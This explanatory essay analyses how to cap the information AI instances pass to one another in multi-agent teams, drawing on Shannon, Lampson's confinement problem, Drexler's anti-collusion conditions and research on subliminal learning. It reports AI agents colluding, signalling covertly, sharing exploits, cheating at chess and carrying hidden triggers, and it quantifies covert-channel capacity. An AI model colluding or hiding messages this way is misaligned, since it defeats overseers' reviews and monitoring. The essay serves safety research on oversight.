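# Limiting how much information AI instances can pass to one another

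## Channels between AI instances and how their capacity is counted

Companies increasingly run several copies of an AI model as a team that divides up a job. Each running copy, or *instance*, has its own inputs and its own context (the text it has received and produced so far). In a simple team, a planner splits the job into tasks, workers carry them out, and a reviewer checks the results before anyone uses them. The instances pass work to one another through messages, shared files and tools such as a database.

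*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of this sort with 1,000 instances. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assigned them to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One instance led and the other 999 helped. Each ran in its own sandbox, a sealed virtual machine without internet access, and could reach the others only through a gateway to two shared stores: a repository of proof files, and a database where the instances claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. A grader checked the submitted proofs, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. The run took 28.7 hours.

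The database and the repository were the channels that Anthropic provided on purpose, but in security work a *channel* is anything one instance can affect and another can observe, whether or not anyone meant it for communication. For example, the time at which a file appears is a channel if another instance can see it. A *covert channel* is one that carries information its designers did not intend it to carry.

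Instances collude when they work together towards an end that their operator would forbid. For example, a reviewer might approve faulty code because it recognises a signal from the worker that wrote it, leaving the operator without an independent review. *Who Else Is In?* (2026), a study of how collusion between AI agents begins, treats this as the central danger because collusion can defeat the checks meant to expose a single agent's misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage, as well as simpler coordination failures, in experiments on groups of Claude agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents using exploits that other agents had shared on a message board.

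Teams can also go wrong without any collusion. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) found that agents in teams were less likely than single agents to look for safety failures in the system as a whole, and more likely to ignore or explain away the ones they encountered. Jones attributes much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Limits on communication would not fix this problem, and they could interfere with a remedy that worked in the experiments, in which a coordinating agent published a safety specification to the rest of the team.

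The ordinary defence against collusion is to have human reviewers or a monitoring model read what the instances write. Reviewers catch only what they understand, and the same content can be written in many ways. Each choice of wording can mean something to a recipient who knows what to look for. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) estimates that typical messages between agents have room for several bits of hidden content per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At three bits per token, a message of 400 tokens has room for 1,200 bits, or about 150 characters of ordinary text. This is an upper limit, reached only if the hidden content determines every free choice of wording and the recipient can decode it, but even one per cent of it is 12 bits. A cap on communication does not require anyone to understand the message, because it limits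 how many different messages could have arrived.

### Bits, entropy and capacity

This way of counting dates from the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1948 paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon treated the meaning of a message as irrelevant to the engineering problem. The important fact for the engineer is that the sender picks the message from a set of possible ones.

A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, which is the number of times one must halve the set to leave a single option. Each extra bit therefore doubles the number of possible messages. A yes/no field carries at most 1 bit, a choice from a list of ten at most about 3.3 bits, and a choice among 1,024 options at most 10 bits.

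When some options are likelier than others, a choice carries less on average. *Entropy* measures that average:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each option and the sum runs over all of them. Shannon's example is a source that emits four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, against 2 bits if all four were equally likely. A reviewer that approves nine submissions in ten produces only 0.47 bits per verdict. Entropy is greatest when the options are equally likely, so no pattern of use can push a yes/no field above 1 bit. Someone designing a limit has to work with that maximum, because a colluding reviewer need not keep to its usual nine in ten.

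*Mutual information* measures how much an observer learns about one thing by seeing another. It is the entropy of the hidden thing minus the entropy that remains after the observation:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose a worker knows whether a file is a test planted by the operator, and a second instance sees one yes/no field that the worker fills in. Both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the field always matches the truth, the second instance learns 1 bit. If the worker fills it in by coin toss, the second instance learns nothing. If the field matches the truth three times in four, the second instance learns about 0.19 bits, rather than 0.75. *Leakage* is the mutual information between X, a fact hidden from the observer, and Y, whatever comes through the channel.

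Shannon explains why errors reduce a channel's information rate by more than the share of symbols that are wrong. If a line carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and one in a hundred arrives wrong, the rate is 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong. If the line is so noisy that the output has nothing to do with the input, half the symbols still come out right by chance, but no information passes.

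The *capacity* of a channel is the largest mutual information that any sender could achieve through it, per use or per second. If the channel has no noise and its signals are of equal length, the capacity per use is log₂ of the number of signals the recipient can tell apart. A teletype with 32 symbols has a capacity of 5 bits per symbol. Shannon calls this the maximum possible rate, and the actual rate depends on the source. Noise lowers capacity, but Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, a suitable encoding can make errors as rare as the sender likes. Adding noise to a suspect channel therefore slows it, but closes it only if the output no longer depends on the input.

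A channel's capacity depends on how many signals the recipient can distinguish, which may be more than the number of options printed on the form. If the reviewer can leave a yes/no field blank, there are three outcomes and the capacity is 1.58 bits. If the recipient can see in which second of a given minute a yes or no arrived, there are 120 combinations and the capacity is 6.9 bits, even though the form still looks like a one-bit form. The entropy of several signals together never exceeds the sum of their separate entropies, so a designer can add up the maximum values of the channels between two instances to get an upper limit on the information that gets through, provided the list of channels is complete.

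### Rates, totals and measured leaks

Shannon defined capacity as a rate, in bits per second, and official thresholds for covert channels later took the same form. A rate limit doesn't cap the total amount of information sent, which can keep growing for as long as the channel stays open. At 1 bit per second, a sender could pass a 128-bit encryption key in just over two minutes, and about 103,000 bits, or some 13 kilobytes (several pages of text), in the 28.7 hours of the Fermat run. An *information budget* instead caps the total, for example at 100 bits, over a message, a task or a whole deployment, so the sender can't get more through by taking longer.

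The same conversion applies to messages. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a worst-case limit on the total leak, which is the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages. A reviewer that returned 100 one-bit verdicts to each of 999 helpers would have sent up to 99,900 bits. A rate limit makes sense when the information is large or soon goes out of date. For a short secret that keeps its value, only the total matters, and capping the total means that at some point the instances must stop exchanging messages or a person must decide to allow them more.

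An upper bound on capacity covers every possible way of using the channels it counts, including ways nobody has thought of, so it may be far higher than what the instances actually send. A measured leak is an estimate of what passed in particular trials, limited by what the method of analysis could detect, and instances that behave differently later can leak more. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) reports both kinds of result for a protocol that admits a message only when it comes with a proof that it obeys fixed rules. Its derived bound limits total leakage to what is still possible through the permitted content plus what can pass through an explicit list of *residual channels*, the ones that remain open. In the trials under the strictest setting, a decoder trying to recover hidden information had an advantage of 0.0000, while a proxy for mutual information was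 0.0636. The difference could come from error in the estimate or from a real dependence that the decoder missed, and these two figures aren't enough to tell which. Only the bound can support a promise about later use, and that promise covers only the channels the bound counts.

### Lampson's service and its bill

Computer security faced this problem half a century before AI teams did. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer on a shared computer who gives confidential data to somebody else's program, the *service*. Confinement is the task of constraining the service so that it can work on the data but cannot pass any of it to the service's owner. Lampson pointed out that a leak is in one way worse than bad work, because bad work leaves the customer with wrong outputs as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

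Some leaks on Lampson's list are crude. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can open, or send the owner a message. Lampson dealt with the first by requiring that a confined program be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. He thought the operating system could prevent leaks through files fairly easily once its designers had found all the places where a program can store something.

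The bill is harder to block, because the owner has to see it to get paid. If the service sets the amount, it can use the amount to encode information about the customer. A bill in whole cents, up to 1,000 dollars, has 100,000 possible amounts, all of which may look reasonable, so it can carry up to 16.6 bits. With a price list of ten permitted amounts, it can carry up to 3.3 bits. Lampson judged that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take further measures. In the last leak on the list, the service varies how heavily it uses the machine, and another program detects the effect on the machine's performance. This channel may be very slow, but Lampson observed, in line with Shannon's result on noise, that a suitable encoding will get information through it as long as the effect is not zero.

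Lampson used "covert" only for channels not intended for information transfer at all, such as the load on the machine. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel that a service might misuse. Schroeder de Witt counts the amount on the bill as a covert channel too, which agrees with the broader definition given earlier.

Lampson's strictest remedy is total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. This is sufficient but, as Lampson admits, quite impractical, since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. To stop leaks through the bill, Lampson proposes *masking*, in which the customer rather than the service determines what goes into the channel. The service's owner publishes prices, the customer works out the bill from them, and the owner may refuse the job, much as in industrial purchase orders. Where enforcing this would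 be too burdensome and the customer can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggests bounding the capacity of the covert channels instead.

Schroeder de Witt considers a customer who cannot work out the bill because the program that produces it is too complicated to certify or hand over. The customer can judge only whether the amount is roughly plausible. Masking then fails, and the only guarantee left is the leakage bound, which is capacity times number of messages. Teams of AI instances are usually in this position. A reviewer's verdict is useful because nobody has worked it out beforehand, so the planner cannot dictate it, and a verdict that can go either way has some capacity. Proposals for AI teams therefore concentrate on making channels small.

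How tight a limit must be depends on how much colluding instances need to tell one another, which may be very little if they are copies of one model with the same habits. Schroeder de Witt argues that a bound on leakage does not necessarily bound harm. It is also unclear whether anyone can check that a limit holds while the agents are working. Lampson doubted that every channel could be rigorously identified in a system of even moderate complexity, and a system of 1,000 instances sharing a database and a repository is much more complex than that.

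## The view that limited channels can prevent collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for writing on nanotechnology, has argued since 2019 that designers can keep AI systems from colluding, partly by limiting their communication. He first made the argument about superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than people at the tasks they perform. People could use such systems to work on AI safety if they could trust the answers. A single system might deceive them to pursue a goal it had picked up in training. Other systems could check its answers, but a familiar objection is that the checkers would collude with it.

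In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler answered that such collusion is fragile and that designers can easily avoid it. He argued that a set of systems could give trustworthy answers even if none was trustworthy alone, provided they had different enough knowledge and purposes. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he traces the idea to a conversation around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who urged him to publish it.

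Drexler treats each system as an actor that may have reasons to deceive and collude. He assumes that developers can control what information the systems receive, both in development and in use, because they are digital. That is a large assumption, since a designer who controls every intended input may still miss a covert channel.

### Six pairs of conditions

Drexler lists conditions that tend to favour collusion and contrasting conditions that tend to impede it. He adds that designers have ordinary engineering reasons to prefer the conditions that impede it, which matters because few developers would adopt a safe design that gave worse results.

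| Favours collusion | Impedes collusion | Why designers might choose it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A1. Few systems, so collusion needs few participants | B1. Many systems, so collusion needs many participants | Several systems with rival proposals produce better answers |
| A2. Collusion succeeds even if some refuse | B2. Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Varied critics catch poor or misleading answers |
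| A3. Similar systems, with shared histories and aims | B3. Different systems, with different histories or opposed aims | Proposers and critics naturally have opposed jobs |
| A4. Any system can communicate with any other | B4. Information flows only through limited channels | Sparse links reduce unwanted dependencies |
| A5. Repeated decisions that others can observe | B5. One-off decisions that others can observe only in part | A fixed model, applied afresh to each problem, gives stable results |
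| A6. All the systems know that these conditions hold | B6. The systems lack shared knowledge of facts that matter to strategy | Each system needs only the information relevant to its task |

The 2019 version had five pairs, none of them specifically about communication. Drexler added a pair for free and constrained communication when he republished the argument online in 2022, and the 2025 essay keeps the longer list. His original argument therefore didn't rely on limiting messages, and since he added that limit it has been one of several supports for the argument.

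### How the conditions work together

Extra critics make a cover-up less likely only to the extent that they differ from one another. Suppose ten critics examine a plan, any one of them can expose a flaw in it, and each would join a cover-up with probability 0.8. If they decide independently, all ten join about 11 per cent of the time. If they are copies that always decide alike, all ten join 80 per cent of the time.

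Using more AI systems helps prevent collusion only if a single refusal spoils the scheme. A commenter on the 2022 version of Drexler's argument pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough allies for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder, and that deliberate diversity can almost guarantee that AI systems' aims will not coincide. The commenter is right when a few colluders are enough, and Drexler is right when every system must cooperate. Suppose that any two colluders can do damage and that each system is independently willing with probability 0.05. The chance of finding at least two willing systems is about 9 per cent among ten systems and about 96 per cent among 100. A large team is safer under Drexler's conditions only if the design gives every critic the power to stop a bad result.

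Systems that are willing to collude still need to know who else is willing, what the plan is and when to carry it out. They may know some of this already from training or from their inputs, but the rest has to reach them through a channel, which constrained communication is meant to limit. Drexler uses "limited causal channels" to mean that one component can affect another only by a few known routes. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and if each system reports only to a human who passes nothing on, none of those pairs is connected. A shared store reconnects them. In Anthropic's Fermat run, 1,000 instances formed 499,500 pairs, and every instance could read the same database and repository.

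Restricting systems to single-move decisions supports the limit in two ways. It prevents the repeated dealings that would let systems learn who reciprocates and punish those who don't, which is how cartels hold together. The worst-case leak also grows with every message, so a system that sends only one and keeps nothing afterwards can leak no more than that message can hold. Drexler returned to the theme in *Role Architectures* (2023), which recommends giving language models episodic tasks, partly to keep them predictable.

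Drexler would also withhold a shared clock from AI systems. A computation that reads the time may give different results on different runs, so developers who want reproducible results have to withhold the clock anyway. Without it, systems cannot act at an agreed moment or in a timed sequence. They also cannot tell when a reply arrived, which closes one timing channel. They may still see the order in which replies arrive, which can also carry information.

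The last condition is a lack of shared knowledge about the situation. A worker that doesn't know who will review its output, or whether the reviewer is a copy of itself, has less reason to count on the reviewer's help. Drexler thinks developers can often leave such facts out of training because the task doesn't require them.

Drexler's later sketch of such a design, *The Open Agency Model*, assigns some AI systems to generate plans and others to criticise them. People choose among the plans with the critics' help, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under separate monitoring. Most plans are discarded, so a system that slips something harmful into a plan can't rely on that plan being used. Drexler stresses that these are roles, and that a model of any capability could fill any of them.

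This design has few links, but some of them can carry a lot of information. A critic has to read the whole plan, and a text of that length can hide many bits. Drexler's condition restricts which components can influence which others, but it does not by itself restrict how much information a permitted message can contain. The two kinds of limit require different engineering, and a design could satisfy the conditions on his list while leaving a colluding proposer plenty of room to signal to a critic.

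A researcher convinced by Drexler's case suggested a use of AI with a much narrower link. Some programs solve mathematical problems by exploring branches and discarding those that provably can't contain the answer. An AI system can advise the program on where to look first. The advice affects how fast the search runs, but the program's rules guarantee that any answer it returns is correct. The researcher thought this was a poor channel for coordinating or gaining power. The approach only works for problems that people can state formally, which excludes much of what they would want to ask.

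### Some designs, or all of them

Drexler opposes the view that any set of superintelligent systems would collude, whatever their design. To refute it, he needs only one kind of design whose systems would not collude. He does not claim that all designs resist collusion, so he does not accept an example of a similar design that would fail as an objection. A critic would have to show that every design fails, or something close to it. Drexler concedes that this is a high bar and says that it should be, because people use the claim of inevitable collusion to dismiss a whole class of safety methods.

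Drexler also thinks nobody has properly made the case that collusion is inevitable. In 2019 he quoted the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had written in 2015 that the argument rested on many unstated assumptions and that no explicit version existed to assess. By 2022 Drexler had still not seen one.

The logic answers one kind of objection, but it doesn't establish the claim. The usual way to show that something exists is to produce an example, and Drexler offers conditions that "tend to disrupt" collusion, not a worked design shown to prevent it. He replies that a property can be very probably true even if it can't be formally proved. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument one about probability, and designs that fail then count as evidence. One commenter made this point, saying that people need to know how likely each approach is to work so they can choose which to pursue.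 Drexler agreed that such considerations need weighing.

Drexler's main conclusion also goes beyond the claim that a collusion-resistant design exists. In 2019 he wrote that collusion could be "readily avoided" and that there was therefore no obstacle to using diverse, high-level AI on safety problems. This follows only if such a design exists and developers can recognise it, build it correctly and keep it intact in use. Elsewhere he makes the weaker claim that arrangements of several systems could improve safety and that they complement efforts to make each system more trustworthy. The conditions he lists support this weaker claim much better.

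### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, gave what he called the standard argument against this view. He described 20 systems much smarter than their operators, each of which would do better if all of them cooperated than if they all betrayed one another. The operators set up incentives meant to make betrayal attractive, but Yudkowsky thought it hubris to expect this to work. The systems might find a strategy that their operators had missed, but they wouldn't need one, because they could simply choose to cooperate. Each would work out how the others were likely to reason, and would cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. People would be left out of this cooperation because they can't model the systems well enough to predict their behavior.

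If Yudkowsky is right, limiting channels does not address the main danger, because systems that coordinate by predicting one another don't need to exchange anything. Only the conditions that systems differ and know little about one another would hinder such coordination, because they make prediction harder.

Drexler first replied that this was not an argument against his proposal, and that dismissing a promising approach requires "something like a theorem". Yudkowsky said that nobody should expect a formal proof. He granted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would fail to cooperate, but thought the harder question was which systems current training methods can produce.

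Drexler had answered a version of the objection in a 2019 footnote. In that version, an isolated superintelligence could infer that others like itself existed and would be inclined to join them. He argued that a system that perceptive would also infer that there were capable systems unlike itself, some of them acting as judges and competitors, and would conclude that collusion was risky or infeasible. This reply works only if the designers have really made the systems different and given some of them reason to expose the rest. Otherwise, a system that inferred its situation accurately would have more reason to collude.

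The discussion then turned to how opposed the systems' aims would have to be to prevent collusion. Yudkowsky said that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but that nobody knew how to instil goals so precisely. Another participant showed that ordinary rivalry is not enough. Suppose that two systems each want sole control of some resource, worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. If people shut both down, each gets 0. If the systems first cooperate against the people and then toss a coin for the resource, each can expect 0.5, so both prefer to cooperate. A commenter on the other side objected that people are potential allies too, so one of the systems might side with them against its rival, especially if it shared some of their aims.

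Rewarding a critic for finding faults in a proposer's plan makes them opponents within the task, but they could still cooperate if both also care about what happens afterwards. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that they need not care. Training selects models for performance on tasks and not for their own survival, he argues, so they don't have long-term goals of their own by default. He dismisses the pessimistic view because it assumes several things at once: that highly intelligent systems will be goal-seeking entities, that all of these will inevitably coordinate, and that they will rebel. He admits, though, that models can learn goal-directed and even self-preserving behaviour from human writing, and that some forms of training could encourage it.

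The dispute with Yudkowsky depends largely on this point, and logic cannot settle it. Claude agents colluded in Anthropic's experiments, so collusion doesn't require superintelligence. But experiments on particular teams can't show that collusion is inevitable, and these agents all came from one developer's family of models, so they were far less diverse than Drexler asks for.

Yudkowsky allowed that people might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but asked what such systems could do to prevent a disaster once somebody built stronger ones, perhaps six months later. Drexler replied that the systems Yudkowsky called weak could still excel at bounded tasks in engineering, planning and adversarial testing, and that people could use them to build defences before the stronger ones arrived. Yudkowsky preferred a single system that was confined to one technical subject and was not supposed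 to think about minds at all. He thought training AI systems to detect one another's deceptions was dangerous because they would have to learn to reason about deception.

The researcher who proposed the search example took a position between the two. Drexler had convinced him that designers could make collusion very unlikely, but only if they worked carefully and used a large group of systems. In an unconstrained contest between two systems, such as a debate before a judge, he expected the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems grew more capable.

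### Copies, the internet and shared training

The objection most relevant to teams of AI instances concerns copies of the same model. One commenter argued that copies have no reason to betray one another if each regards its own decision as settling what the others will do. A copy that reasons this way can expect the others to cooperate whenever it does, without hearing from them. The commenter thought such collusion reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it. A participant in the discussion of *Collusion is just cooperation that you don’t like* also expected any superintelligence, friendly or not, to be able to cooperate with other instances of itself.

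Drexler accepted much of this. He wrote that copies given identical inputs will give identical answers, so if one deceives, they all do. Copies given different inputs might still give deceptive answers that support one another. He concluded that for some purposes a designer should treat any number of copies as one source of information, so that ten approvals from ten copies would count as one. He would use systems that are not copies for roles that need independence, such as proposer and critic.

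He also argued that some constraints work even on copies. Limits on communication can block any coordination that depends on facts one copy has learned and the others have not. Suppose an operator has hidden a test in one of 1,024 equally likely files, and one instance has discovered which. The other copies need 10 bits to identify the file. If the only channel between them carries 1 bit in total, using it still leaves 512 possible files. Without a shared clock, copies can't time their actions together. Auditors can also save an instance's state and rerun it many times with altered inputs, which makes some kinds of deception unwise because the instance can't tell which run counts.

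Limiting channels can stop copies from sharing private facts, but it can't remove a policy that every copy learned in training, or one that each could work out from facts they can all see. A reviewer inclined to go easy on its copies' work needs no message to do so, provided it can recognise the work. Even separate models may fall into such patterns. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that language-model agents in market settings have divided up commodities among themselves without explicit instructions to collude.

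The same commenter doubted that anyone could meaningfully restrict communication between models that interact over the internet, and expected companies to deploy many models there because it is profitable. Drexler replied that this shows only that flawed security might cause one of his six conditions to fail for some channels. His answer is logically sound, and the Fermat run shows that a company can keep 1,000 instances off the internet for more than a day. But an agent that books travel or answers customers has to interact with the outside world, where it can leave traces that other agents may find. Designers of such agents would have to rely on the remaining conditions.

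Another objection was that large language models learn from much the same text, so they share much of their knowledge whatever their designers intend. Drexler replied similarly that this one condition will not help for some tasks. He had also argued in 2019 that broad knowledge is compatible with safe work. His example was machine translation, which benefits from knowledge of history, sport and chemistry even though its task is narrow. He wants to withhold knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which systems are taking part and what each has seen.

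Shared general knowledge still weakens a limit on communication, because it lets systems convey more with each bit. If two models would generate the same list of 1,024 plans in the same order, one can identify a plan to the other with 10 bits, however long the plan would be if written in full. Systems with different training would need more bits to describe it. Diversity therefore affects how tight the limit needs to be, as well as how inclined the systems are to collude.

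### No figure for the limit

Drexler proposed metering information flows and restarting systems in 2015, but neither his 2019 chapter nor the later versions of the argument about collusion state in bits how much may pass between two systems, per message or in total. Without a stated limit, a team with a one-bit link and a team that exchanges whole documents along a few approved routes could both claim to have constrained communication. Drexler also doesn't specify how many systems are enough, how different they must be, or how far one condition can make up for another, such as whether a tighter channel could compensate for using copies.

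The later restatements do not close this gap. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler judged that his general model of AI development still fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. The 2025 essay on safety without trust repeats both lists. It adds that progress in aligning individual systems remains extremely important, partly because better-aligned systems are more useful, but that people can use advanced AI safely without waiting for a breakthrough.

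Drexler's tone has become somewhat more cautious. In his November 2025 essay on what AI systems want, he writes that organising AI into separate roles for planning, choosing, acting and assessing reduces risk without eliminating it, and that he has not yet supplied detailed designs. A subsequent retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, names three things that disrupt collusion: adversarial roles, diverse training and constrained communication. Companies that build a team from many instances of one model give up diverse training, so they have to rely more on the other two.

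## Memory resets and isolation between instances

An instance that cannot message others running alongside it can still leave information for the instance that takes over its work. A limit on communication therefore has to cover what passes from one task to the next as well as between instances running at the same time. A *memory reset* returns an instance to a fixed earlier state, so it keeps nothing from the last task. Lampson required the same of a confined program in 1973, and Drexler later applied the idea to AI.

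### Metered knowledge and fixed starting points

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) asked what developers should do if AI systems became able to improve themselves rapidly before anyone knew how to make them safe. He assumed that nobody could tell what such a system knew by inspecting it, so he proposed controlling the information it received.

Developers would first have a capable system build the most compact system that could still learn. Scoring for compactness, measured by minimum description length (MDL), would remove whatever the learner doesn't need, such as vocabulary, which is bulky and easy to teach later. Developers would then teach copies of this nearly empty learner one subject each, such as theorem proving or aircraft design, and control everything the copies were taught. Drexler calls this *knowledge metering*. It limits a system's knowledge regardless of how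 the system stores it.

A series of engineering tasks may also reveal a good deal about the customers and the outside world. Drexler proposed *checkpoint and restart* to stop this information from building up. Developers save the system's state once its teaching is complete, and begin every task from that saved state. He noted that this also makes faults easier to trace.

Strict restarts would also discard useful discoveries, so Drexler allowed systems to keep the products of their tasks, such as theorems or circuit designs, in a canonical form (one permitted way of writing each product). In his main example, some components generate engineering designs, others test them, and a curator stores the good ones in a catalogue for later tasks. The catalogue is still a channel, because the choice between two equally good designs can encode one bit of information, but it can carry much less than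 a free-form diary.

Drexler wrote that these techniques "cannot ensure safety" on their own, because people could combine narrow specialists into a system with broad and dangerous abilities. Today's language models also differ greatly from the nearly empty learners he described, since they have learned from an enormous amount of text before an operator first uses them. The operator can't limit what they have already learned, but can still control what each instance receives and keeps from then on.

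### How much can cross a reset

Suppose an operator restarts an instance after every task and lets it pass its successor a note of at most k bits. Let T be everything that happened during the task, N the note, and Y anything the successor later does. If the note is the only route between them, then

I(T;Y) ≤ H(N) ≤ k

because the successor cannot get more out of the note than the note contains. If k is 10, no more than 10 bits about the task get across, even if the instance read millions of words while doing it.

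How much information passes through many resets depends on whether notes accumulate. With a limit of 10 bits per note, if each note replaces the one before, an instance that starts after 1,000 resets still has at most 10 bits about everything that came earlier. If the notes go into a log that later instances read, n resets with a limit of k bits per note can add up to nk bits to the log. A thousand 10-bit notes hold 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of ordinary text. In a team, n counts every instance's resets, so 1,000 instances that each reset ten times could put 100,000 bits into a shared log.

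The calculation fails if an instance can influence its successor in some other way, for example by leaving files in a folder the successor opens or affecting which task comes next. The operator has to add the capacity of each such route to k.

Commercial memory systems allow far more than 10 bits. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for its hosted agents, explains that each session starts with a fresh context by default, but developers can attach up to eight memory stores. Each store holds up to 2,000 files of up to 100 kilobytes, so eight stores can hold 1.6 gigabytes, or 12.8 billion bits. At 10 bits per reset, filling one file would take 80,000 resets. These caps keep storage manageable but are far too loose to hinder collusion.

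### What is left after the context is cleared

A language model retains nothing between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a function that turns a prompt into an answer, so continuity depends on someone including earlier material in the next prompt. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists three places where a deployed system holds information: the weights (the numbers fixed by training), the context, and external stores such as logs, user profiles and documents. Starting a new session clears only the context.

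Isolation means giving each instance its own workspace, with no shared files and no network connection to the others. It closes some of the remaining routes for passing information, but the instances need several of them to do their work.

| What survives a reset | What it can carry | Does isolation close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff notes | Anything the last instance wrote about its progress | No, because the successor needs the note; the operator can only cap it |
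| Memory files | Facts, preferences and lessons from earlier sessions | Yes, if the operator attaches no store that other instances have written to |
| Shared repositories | Finished work, including every free choice of wording and layout | In part: instances can work on separate copies, but someone has to merge them |
| Tickets and task databases | Who did what, and any comments | In part: the operator can show each instance only its own ticket |
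| Caches (saved copies that speed up repeat requests) | Traces of what earlier instances asked for | Yes inside a disposable workspace; no in an outside service that several instances use |
| Logs | A record of the whole session | Yes, unless a later process passes parts of them to other instances |
| Later training data | Patterns in what the instances wrote | No, because the information arrives through the weights |

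Memory files also connect instances that run at the same time. According to Anthropic's documentation, changes to a store sync across all the sessions that share it, and sessions can write to an attached store unless the developer chooses read-only access. Anthropic also warns that an attacker could plant instructions that trick an agent into writing malicious content to the store, which later sessions would then trust. Two colluding instances could use the same route without an attacker.

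Read-only access prevents this if the file system enforces it, as it does here. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests a read-only store for the whole organisation and a writable one for each user. Information then can't pass between users through these stores, though it can still build up across one user's sessions. The system also logs which session made each change, which helps investigators afterwards but doesn't reduce how much information gets through.

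Barring instances from writing to memory may not isolate them if a separate process reads their session records. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and updates the agents' memory, with or without human approval. It can pass lessons from one agent to others. An instance with no writable store still leaves a record of its session, and if dreaming covers that record, some of its content may reach later instances. An operator who relies on resets would have to switch dreaming off or count its output toward the limit on what instances can pass to one another.

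*RPMem* (2026) presents a method that converts each session into parameters, which are numbers that act on the model directly, and merges them with those from earlier sessions. Clearing the context would leave this memory intact, and a reviewer couldn't check it by reading it. To erase it, the operator would have to delete the added parameters or restore an earlier copy.

The Fermat run had strong isolation by these standards, but its instances still needed their two shared stores to divide the proof. Isolation also blocks only the routes its designers know about, and finding other routes is a separate problem.

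### Traits that survive filtering

Developers often train new models on text that earlier models wrote. This text can carry information through any number of memory resets, because training on it changes the weights from which every new instance starts. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this can happen even when the text is filtered for unwanted content, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

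Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than such numbers and separators, which left 10,000 examples. They trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on those examples and then asked it for its favourite animal. Students often named the teacher's favourite. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but less consistently in the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B.

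Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the student and teacher starting with the same weights. In that case, training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any subject moves its weights towards the teacher's, which can also transfer other traits. The filter does little to limit how much information the examples can carry. If each example contained ten numbers, at nearly 10 bits per number, the whole set would have room for about a million bits, while picking one animal out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits.

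The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their best result for wolves with Qwen's standard opening instruction, the share of answers naming the animal rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. When they removed that instruction for testing, the same student named wolves only 12.9 per cent of the time. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that it was a by-product of LoRA. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

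Tang and colleagues also tested how closely related two models must be for one to pass a trait to the other. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any student in the comparison group did, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, 19 per cent of students did so, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, the figures were 14 per cent and 2.5 points. All of these shares were well above chance. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), by contrast, found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student for cats, dogs or tigers. Unrelated models can apparently pass on traits in some cases, but the risk is much greater between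 copies of one model, and most teams of instances consist of such copies.

Rewriting the data may not remove the signal either. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only each number's frequency. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. In those models, part of the signal was in how often the teacher produced each number, which sorting or shuffling the lists would not have changed. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling removed most of the effect, so the result may not generalise.

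In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred worrying traits between copies of one model by training a student on number lists from a teacher. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and never on prompts with men's names. Another teacher cheated at a computer chess game, and students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, against 10.9 per cent for the original model. Colluding instances could use a rule like the one about names, which has no visible effect until a trigger appears.

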